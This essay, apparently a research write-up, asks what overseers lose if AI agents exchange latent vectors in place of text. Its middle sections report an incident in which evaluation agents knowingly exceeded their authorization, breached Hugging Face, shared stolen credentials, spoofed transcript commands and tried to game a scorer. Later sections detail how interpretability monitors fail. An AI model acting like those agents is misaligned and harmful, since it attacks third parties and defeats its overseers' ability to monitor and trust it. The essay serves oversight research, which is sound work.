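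Инк also describes earlier OpenAI research, apparently *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation for the same result. A company that serves millions of requests would need that extra computation for each one.

### What Astra suggests about incentives

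If the reports are right, OpenAI adopted a technique that offers better performance for the money even though it could weaken monitoring, which supports the premise that developers adopt what performs better. But OpenAI also says it kept the depth low, so it apparently valued readable reasoning enough to limit the change, though not enough to avoid it. It has its own reasons to keep the depth low, since it relies on chains of thought to detect misbehaviour and used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring.

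A latent channel between agents would be harder to adopt than a loop, because a loop is part of the model from the start and needs no adapter, message format or agreement with anyone else. But latent messages would be more attractive if models already reasoned in vectors. To send text, such a model would have to translate its reasoning into words only so that another model could turn them back into vectors. Skipping the text would therefore save much more than it would for an agent that writes out its reasoning anyway.

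Competition discourages restraint, because a company that accepts the drawbacks of readable text may lose customers to one that doesn't. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki proposed common limits on how capable developers make their models, in force until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He suggested that developers all measure capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no mention of any other developer agreeing to it.

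OpenAI has since moved on to newer models. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (24 November 2026) refers to a GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's September statements about depth and monitoring may not apply to that version.

### Signs of a shift

If companies switched to latent messages for communication between their models, there would be public signs of it. Providers would have to let customers extract and insert caches or hidden states, and a protocol such as A2A would need a format for them that identifies the model version and the layer. Support in common software such as vLLM would be an earlier sign, because it would let many developers try latent messages without building their own tools.

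Outsiders would see much less of what happens inside a company. A fall in the number of tokens that agents generate would be ambiguous, since it could also come from more concise text or shorter reasoning. Access to the company's code would be more informative. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

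An assessor could tell from source code whether agents pass internal states to each other, but would have to check for this. Apollo's assignment includes testing whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine its safeguards, so a latent channel would be directly relevant. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

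New experiments could also change the outlook. The strongest evidence would come from a latent channel that outperformed equally well-trained text agents using the same amount of compute, on long tasks and with models as large as those companies deploy. HyLaT took a step toward this test by comparing its method with trained text agents, but its models were small and the text agents were still slightly more accurate.

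Some developments are weaker evidence of a move away from text than they look. A company that reuses caches to avoid processing the same text twice may still keep every message in writing, and a patent application such as the one for Latent Cache Flow shows only that someone expects the method to have commercial value. A complete log of written messages would not prove that models still communicate only in text, because they could have sent vectors alongside the messages.

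## What overseers gain from text messages and would lose

Overseers can use written messages between agents in five ways. Software can read a message such as "The pump failed on Tuesday" before delivery and stop the receiver from acting on it. After an incident, investigators can use stored messages to work out what happened and which agent was responsible. Engineers can search messages for errors, such as a wrong date that several agents have copied. Messages can also show what agents were trying to do, which is often unclear from the result alone.

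These uses require different things from the record. A filter only has to detect that something looks wrong, though it must do so within seconds. Investigators can take weeks, but they need to know who wrote what and whether the record is genuine. Replacing text with latent messages could therefore make one use impossible while barely affecting another.

### Why written reasoning is worth monitoring

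The best-developed argument for reading what models write is about the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why monitoring the chain of thought can work.

Text messages can show overseers a model's reasoning for two reasons. The first is necessity. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This habit is less dependable because training could remove it.

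A chain of thought may also reveal intentions that training penalises in an answer, because developers often train reasoning models only on whether the final result is right. Models that cheated in tests have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their chains of thought. Researchers have also used chains of thought to spot faulty tests and signs that a model was only pretending to share its developer's goals.

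According to the paper, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety, because the model may have done the harmful reasoning internally, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Developers can also make chains of thought less informative by rewarding models for how their reasoning looks, by scaling up training that rewards only results, or by adopting latent reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 monitorability evaluations suggested that the length of a chain of thought also affects how easily it can be monitored. GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor.

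### From notes to messages

The necessity argument also applies to messages, though for a different reason. The receiver hasn't read the sender's material, so if text is their only link, the text must contain everything the receiver learns from the sender, though it can omit the sender's reasons or doubts.

Agents may also be less frank in their messages than in their chains of thought. An agent that has learned not to mention misconduct in its answers might also leave it out of its messages.

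A latent channel weakens the necessity argument more when it feeds state from the sender's late layers into the receiver's early ones. When two copies of a model share a cache, each layer of the receiver reads keys and values from the same layer of the sender. Nothing returns from a late layer to an early one, so the agents gain information but no extra room for long unwritten reasoning. Interlat feeds the output of the sender's last layer into the receiver's first. Four 36-layer agents connected this way could perform 144 successive layer steps without writing anything. LatentMAS gets a similar effect inside each agent by feeding hidden states back into the model.

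### What investigators learned from the July 2026 messages

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, left an unusually large record of agents writing to each other. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and return a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but they downloaded software through a shared server running a program called Artifactory, and they could create folders on that server.

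On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible and created a folder named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The letters "zz" put the message at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order. Other agents replied by creating their own folders. By 13 July, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators also had around 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and chain of thought.

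The transcripts gave a fuller picture of the agents' motives than Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute any flag. They didn't submit these flags because, after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. Many of the agents hoped Hugging Face held clues about this scorer.

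METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined the attack at its busiest time. By this classification, about 60 joined mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions, so people can disagree about motives even when they have a detailed written record.

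The agents expected a scorer to check their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. Hugging Face's server logs could hardly have shown that the attack was based on this mistake.

The messages also showed what individual agents contributed. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them for the others. The next morning it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose files. Another agent reproduced the trick and shared it, and hundreds of agents then turned to the attack. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's coordinators. A different coordinator, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], had sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, though most of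 these were for projects to fool the scorer.

Many agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Knowing this helps developers, because agents that misunderstand a rule need a different remedy from agents that understand it and carry on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. The messages also recorded some restraint. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering.

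By reading the records, OpenAI also found faults in the benchmark and in training. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI then reviewed chains of thought from a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack. It found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to exchange, had risen sharply during the run.

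The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Agents had developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and at least 96 transcripts contained commands faked this way. In one, the agent seems to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read them.

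### What readable text did not prevent

OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI describes the main events as follows.

| Date in 2026 | What people or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting unauthorised internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
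| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents that used Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

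Leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages in early July. By the time of the 19 July alert, the attack was over and Hugging Face had disclosed it. That alert, like the one in June, came from network and account activity, not from message content.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluation. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI built the system after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, the responders correctly identified the message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe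 alert is a false alarm.

### The same agents with caches

The agents could not easily have improvised a way to exchange caches instead of folder names. An agent in a sandbox can create folders, but it normally has no access to its own cache, which is controlled by the software running the model. OpenAI would have had to provide the channel, perhaps as part of the collaboration tool that already lets some agents delegate work. This example assumes that it did, and that the agents otherwise behaved the same way and still wrote chains of thought.

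The messages would have been much larger. At 30 tokens each, and with caches the size of Qwen3-8B's, the roughly 63,000 written messages would have taken up about 280 GB instead of several megabytes. Most other records would be unaffected:

| Record | What it showed in July | If agents exchange caches |
|---|---|---|
| Network and account logs | The activity behind the alerts of 27 June and 19 July | Unchanged |
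| Tool calls | The agents' commands, apart from the faked ones | Unchanged |
| Traces at other companies | Credentials, a server name and an account that linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's | Unchanged |
| Outcomes | Copied files and unsolved tasks | Unchanged |
| Chains of thought | The agents' reasons for joining | Unchanged while agents still write them |
| Messages | Requests, assignments, objections and shared methods | At most the sender, receiver, time and size |

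Overseers could still stop many harmful actions in time. OpenAI has a tool that reviews commands needing special permission before they run, and it doesn't depend on messages between agents. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident, OpenAI found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But overseers would lose a source of early warning. The stolen credentials appeared on the board 19 hours before an agent first used a malicious dataset to extract files from Hugging Face, and a monitor that read the board could have raised the alarm in that time.

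Investigators could also reconstruct the outline of the attack. The two companies discovered they were investigating the same incident because credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and because OpenAI's server name and the same outside account appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Investigators would find it harder to explain why the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack suddenly rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July. They would see agents load a cache and then start attacking Hugging Face, which would suggest that the cache influenced them but wouldn't show what it contained.

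A latent channel could make it easier to assign responsibility in one way, because the software that delivers caches could reliably record who sent what to whom. On the July board, anyone could sign a message with any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents later posted keys for digital signatures, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. A delivery log would not distinguish an order from a warning, though, so the agent that objected to the email and the agents that handed out assignments would all appear only as senders.

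Engineers could still find errors that show up in results, such as tasks that no agent solves, but errors that spread between agents would be harder to trace. In July, one agent wrongly predicted a wave of crashes and restarts and persuaded others to speed up their plans. In text messages, an investigator can find the false prediction and the agents that acted on it. If the agents exchanged caches instead, the prediction might first appear in the receivers' chains of thought, and its source would be hard to identify.

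If agents sent each other vectors instead of text, an investigator could still read some of their motives in their chains of thought. But some of the reasons given there make little sense without the messages. One agent had plenty of budget left, so it hesitated to end its run early for an experiment that would help the others. Other agents urged it to go ahead ("SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW"), and it agreed. Without the messages, an investigator would see it change its mind but not the pressure on it. If the agents also reasoned in vectors, the investigator would have to infer their motives from their actions alone.

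Keeping the sender's complete transcript would make up for some of the loss, because it contains all the text the sender could have drawn on. If the sender had received caches, the investigator would also need the transcripts of the models that sent them. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and nothing in them would mark which part had influenced the receiver, so an investigator would have to search all of them to replace a 30-token message.

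### How transparent text is

The July messages also show that text can be far from transparent. They were strings of abbreviations, code names and version numbers that METR's investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Such agents can leave out much of what a human reader would need.

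AI agents also did most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse the records, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages, some of which were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Its account of how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless title did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

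Researchers are now studying how such shorthand develops. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents GlossoGen, an open-source platform for controlled experiments on communication between language-model agents. In one scenario, an alien that communicates through sounds and colours falls ill on Earth. One agent is with the alien but knows nothing about its anatomy, and the other is a doctor who can only advise remotely. The alien's condition worsens as they talk, so the agents have a reason to shorten their messages from one round to the next. In early experiments with another scenario, a spot-the-difference game, agents under pressure developed their own language.

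The start-up Emergence observed something similar among agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), the agents invented shorthand and gave words new meanings, and up to half of their messages were incomprehensible to people. A person who had followed the conversation from the beginning might have understood more.

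A reader can also understand a text but miss what it will do to a model. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model picks up a trait from training data that someone could read in full without noticing the trait. This effect comes from training, not from messages. Models may also deliberately hide information in text that looks ordinary.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is how well a reader can follow the text, from coverage, which is how much of the relevant reasoning the text contains. The July messages had low legibility for people. The sentence about the pump is legible but has low coverage, because it omits the doubt about the date. A cache of the log has far more coverage but isn't legible until someone applies a tool to it.

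The difference between text and a cache is bigger than the difference between clear and obscure text. Investigators can search text even if they don't understand it and have no access to the model that wrote it. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts for the investigation with a simple search for the board's address followed by "zz". Someone with only a cache cannot search it for "Hugging Face" and may not be able to tell whether it concerns Hugging Face at all.

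Encoded files fall between plain text and internal states in how easily overseers can read them. More than a million of the 1.2 million entries on the July board were fragments of files, mostly compressed ones, that nobody could read directly. METR's investigators reassembled and decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Standard software restores the exact contents of a compressed file, and anyone can repeat the process to check the result, but tools that describe internal states in words produce an interpretation, which may be wrong.

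### Whether a harmful plan could persist unseen

*Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, an essay about LatentMAS, argues that if an agent forms a plan against people's interests, perhaps by accident, latent messages would let it pass the plan to the next agent without putting it into words. The hidden plan might survive many handoffs and grow worse along the way. The essay acknowledges that the plan might also fade or correct itself, and its author knows of no study of how latent thoughts develop over very long periods.

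Existing experiments support the first step, that a cache can contain something that changes what the next agent does. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a receiver extracted invented facts from a LatentMAS cache without error. In *Agent Primitives*, a receiver followed an instruction planted in a document far more often when it received a cache than when it received text. Such content could also plausibly survive a short chain of agents, because LatentMAS copies earlier agents' keys and values and each agent adds its own.

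There is much less reason to expect the plan to grow worse. LatentMAS involves no training across the handoffs, so nothing rewards agents for passing on a harmful plan. The essay describes this lack of training as a danger because no training signal keeps the messages stable. A plan could also do damage only through commands or written output, which overseers can still monitor.

The July agents passed on their plans openly in text. The essay underestimates what text allows when it says that, before latent messages, agents could pass harmful plans to each other only by hiding them in innocent-looking text. The agent that founded the message board sent its notes to a successor with a larger budget, which then gave work to many others. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator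 access. The plans and tools persisted in text because nobody was reading it closely enough. Investigators could still read the text afterwards, which they might not be able to do with latent messages.

To test the essay's main claim, researchers could give the first agent in a long chain a hidden goal, pass only latent messages between agents, and measure how often the last agent acts on the goal. In a second set of runs, they would replace one message in the middle with one from an unrelated chain. If the goal still affected the last agent, it would have reached that agent some other way, such as through shared files or the task instructions. Running the same chain with text messages would show whether latent messages preserve the goal better or only make it harder to see.

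## Translating latent messages into words

An investigator who has only a cache could still learn something from it with a translator, a tool that describes internal states in human language. A translator's sentences can be fluent but wrong, so anyone who relies on one needs to know what a correct translation would be and how to check for it. Software that translates between human languages learns from texts that exist in both languages, but latent messages come with no such paired texts.

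### Messages that produce the same beliefs

Andreas and colleagues faced this problem in 2017 with small networks that exchanged vectors in games. They defined a translation by its effect on the listener: a vector and a sentence mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let x_a be what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes. A message z gives the listener the belief

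β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

and the mismatch between a vector z and a sentence z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[ Σ β(z, x_b) · ln( β(z, x_b) / β(z′, x_b) ) ]

The sum runs over the situations the speaker could be in, and E averages over the circumstances in which the messages are likely to occur. The mismatch is zero when the beliefs agree, and the translator picks the sentence with the lowest q. With invented numbers for the pump and a single circumstance, the calculation looks like this:

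| Message | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's vector | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| "The pump failed on Tuesday." | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| "It probably failed on Tuesday, possibly on Monday." | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Andreas and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm from translation in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1. If the mismatch is at most D, a rational listener who gets the translation earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than one who understands the vector. This limit is about 0.2 for the hedged sentence, but for the blunt one it is above 1, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

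They considered judging a translation by the listener's behaviour instead, but rejected the idea because it can favour false translations. Suppose one language has a word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. When the target is a hexagon, only "few" is sure to make the listener pull the right lever, so a translator that optimises behaviour would choose that false description. Overseers want to know what agents told each other, so beliefs are the better standard for them too.

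The experiments covered two games about identifying a colour or a picture of a bird, and the driving game with the two cars. For the driving game, people recruited online played nearly 400 rounds and exchanged more than 2,000 messages, which supplied the sentences. In the main test, a simulated human listener received a translated message and had to say which of two situations the speaker had been in. On colours and birds, matching beliefs beat both random translation and a conventional method that picks the likeliest sentence. The driving game was much harder:

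| Speaker and message | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Agent's vector, random translation | 50% |
| Agent's vector, conventional method | 45% |
| Agent's vector, matched beliefs | 57% |
| Person's own message | 77% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so a reader of the translated vectors learned little about where the cars were. The simulated listener agreed with real people only 77% of the time on this game.

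Messages that produce similar beliefs about the speaker's situation can come from speakers with different intentions. Suppose one log reader wants the warranty claim to succeed and another wants it to fail, and both send the same vector after reading the same log. The sentence about Tuesday is a correct translation of both messages but reveals neither reader's aim. Andreas and colleagues could leave intentions out because their players shared one reward. One could add the speaker's goals to x_a, but the calculation would then require knowing how often agents with each goal send each vector, which is what an overseer is trying to find out.

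The method also needs a collection of human messages from the same game and a model of which vectors the agent sends in which situation. For a language-model agent, the situation can be thousands of tokens of context, so none of the newer tools calculates q. But q is still a useful standard for judging these tools, because it compares what a person would believe about the log after reading the translation with what the receiver believes.

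### Words that a state makes likely

The simplest current method, the "logit lens", uses the model's own output matrix to convert a hidden state from a middle layer into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. It works fairly well near the top of a model and poorly in lower layers, which represent things in different coordinates.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, which they introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer l, they measured how a small change in the hidden state h_l changes the final layer's states at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

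J_l = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_l ]

lens(h_l) = softmax( W · norm( J_l · h_l ) )

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers, although neither word was in the sentence.

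To check that such words matter to the model, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped one part of the vector for its choice with the same part of the vector for another. Swapping the expressible part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens also helped them examine a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading and conceal that it did so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions, but never did for an ordinary version of the model.

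The lens can detect only concepts that fit in a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. For the pump, it might return "Tuesday", "Monday", "pump" and "repair", and a reader couldn't tell from these which day the pump failed. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense to people either. Anthropic also reports that Claude still talks normally and recalls simple facts when researchers suppress the states the lens can read, so the lens can't read much of what the model does.

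### Asking questions about a state

An overseer who has a particular suspicion may prefer to ask a question. In LatentQA, a method that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model learns to answer questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied material. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The target model reads a text, and the software copies its hidden states at one or more positions.
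2. The software writes a prompt for the oracle, a further-trained copy of the target, with one placeholder per copied state and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each copied state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.
4. The oracle answers in ordinary text.

Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the copied positions. For Qwen3-8B, training took only ten GPU-hours.

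The hardest tests used facts that were in the target's weights but not in its input. In one, researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. In another, the target had learned the tastes and origins of 100 invented people and then read only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

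These tests exclude text inversion, an easy way to succeed in which an oracle reconstructs the text the target has read and answers from that, as any reader of the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. At the factory, an oracle that recovers the log from the log reader's states would be useful to an overseer who doesn't have the log, but it would not show what the log reader concluded.

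Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give wrong answers, and answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express doubt. An oracle can also make up a plausible story from the question itself. If an overseer asks whether the sender was hiding the date, the oracle may invent a reason for hiding it.

### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, connected two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state h in place of a token embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original state. Training reduces the squared error

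L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where R is the reconstructor. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average state and 1 if it is perfect. Both copies first practise on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary texts, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

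Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The descriptions also showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned any suspicion in its written output.

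Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its state included that word. The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", had the reconstructor turn both versions into states, and added the difference between them to the model's own state. The edit worked about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model was using, though the test involved a single rhyme, which is very different from a message between agents.

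### Which tools have read actual messages

The lens, the oracles and the NLAs work on states inside a single model or its fine-tuned variants. Two studies have instead applied sparse autoencoders to messages that pass between models.

In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), one image network sends another a vector of 64 numbers to identify a target picture. A sparse autoencoder broke these messages down into features from a set of 1,024, which the researchers could compare with the pictures. Messages about portraits lay closer to features for people, and messages about places lay closer to features for landscapes and city scenes. The features tracked broad subjects even for kinds of pictures that were not in the autoencoder's training data.

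In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) studied Vision Wormhole messages between Qwen3.5-9B and the much smaller LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. Each message is a grid of 1,026 positions with 512 numbers each, about 2 MB in all. Keeping only four features per position made the message 128 times smaller. In a single run, average accuracy on seven benchmarks went from 49.85% to 49.77%, though accuracy on one programming benchmark fell by almost four points.

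This result shows that the messages can be compressed, but it reveals little about what they mean. Nobody checked what the features stand for. Only 50 of the 4,096 features were active, and nearly the same ones appeared in maths, medicine and programming, so an overseer could hardly tell the subject from which features are active. Wu and Zhu also caution that most of the savings may not come from sparse features. The useful content is in only 18 of the positions, and sending those at lower precision would take 18 KB, compared with 16 KB for the sparse version.

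| Tool | What a reader gets | Tested on messages between models? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | A sentence from a fixed stock | Yes, between small game-playing networks | Little better than chance in the driving game |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single tokens | No | Shows no relations between concepts |
| Activation oracles | Answers to questions | No | Confident wrong guesses |
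| NLAs | A few short paragraphs | No | Invented details |
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of active features | Yes, between image networks and between vision-language models | Features may have no clear meaning |

The language-model tools would need to be adapted to read real messages. The Claude NLAs in the main evaluations read a layer two-thirds of the way up the model, whereas Du and colleagues' Interlat sends states from the last layer. None of the tools was trained to read the keys and values in a cache. An overseer with access to the sender can instead record the hidden states from which the sender computes its cache. But the tools were trained on states that follow ordinary text, so they may misread the "latent thoughts" in LatentMAS.

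### Invented details

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions against the texts, they found many false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several neighbouring positions. In the pump example, an overseer could probably trust that the message concerned an equipment failure, but the day of the failure is the kind of detail that an NLA gets wrong.

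Reconstruction seems to offer only a limited check on a description, even though a false description should produce the wrong state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. Deleting true claims made it worse on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims in any one description were true.

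*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a score based on reconstruction was higher for the true account of a state than for accounts of other states in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same state with one or more claims falsified, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time. Changing one token of a description rotated the reconstructed state by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real state. With an error that large, the effect of replacing "Tuesday" with "Monday" would probably be too small to detect.

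A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the training goal doesn't require a description to be related in meaning to its state. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for straying from normal language keep the descriptions in English. In early runs without that initial training, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores rose.

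The developers tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against hidden codes, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because paraphrasing preserves false claims as well as true ones.

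Quoting the source text can also raise the score. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried a version that receives 12 consecutive states, which is closer to a latent message. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. The paper describes this as not yet a major problem, because scores on its other evaluations did not suffer.

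### Content without a short wording

Some of what a state contains may be impossible to express concisely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that models with an implanted backdoor may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. An NLA with a score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that matters.

Much of what is lost in converting a state to text may not matter. Wenzel's experiments suggested that the lost features mostly encode wording. The 59% and 5% results for the lens support the same conclusion, since the small expressible part of a concept determined what the model reported. But both findings concern concepts that have names, so they are weak evidence about anything a model might compute that people have no word for.

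The length of the descriptions is a more practical obstacle. At 500 tokens per state, describing every position of a 2,000-token maintenance log would produce a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so users have to choose positions, and they may choose badly. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens per response revealed this suspicion in fewer cases than the written text did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

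### When messages change and the translator doesn't

Developers keep training their models after a translator has learned from one version, but small changes seem to do the translator little harm. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned descendants of the original model and found little loss in the variance explained. Karvonen and colleagues also found secrets in fine-tuned models using oracles trained only on the original.

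Training a latent channel is a different kind of change from fine-tuning. The training behind Interlat's eight-vector messages, for example, doesn't reward the sender for keeping its vectors similar to those of ordinary text. If developers also penalised a sender whenever the translator found something bad, the sender could learn to write messages that the translator misreads. The experiments with fine-tuned models test neither case. Developers could retrain and retest the translator after each change, but this takes time and computing power. An NLA for Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 GPUs.

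### A test with a planted fact

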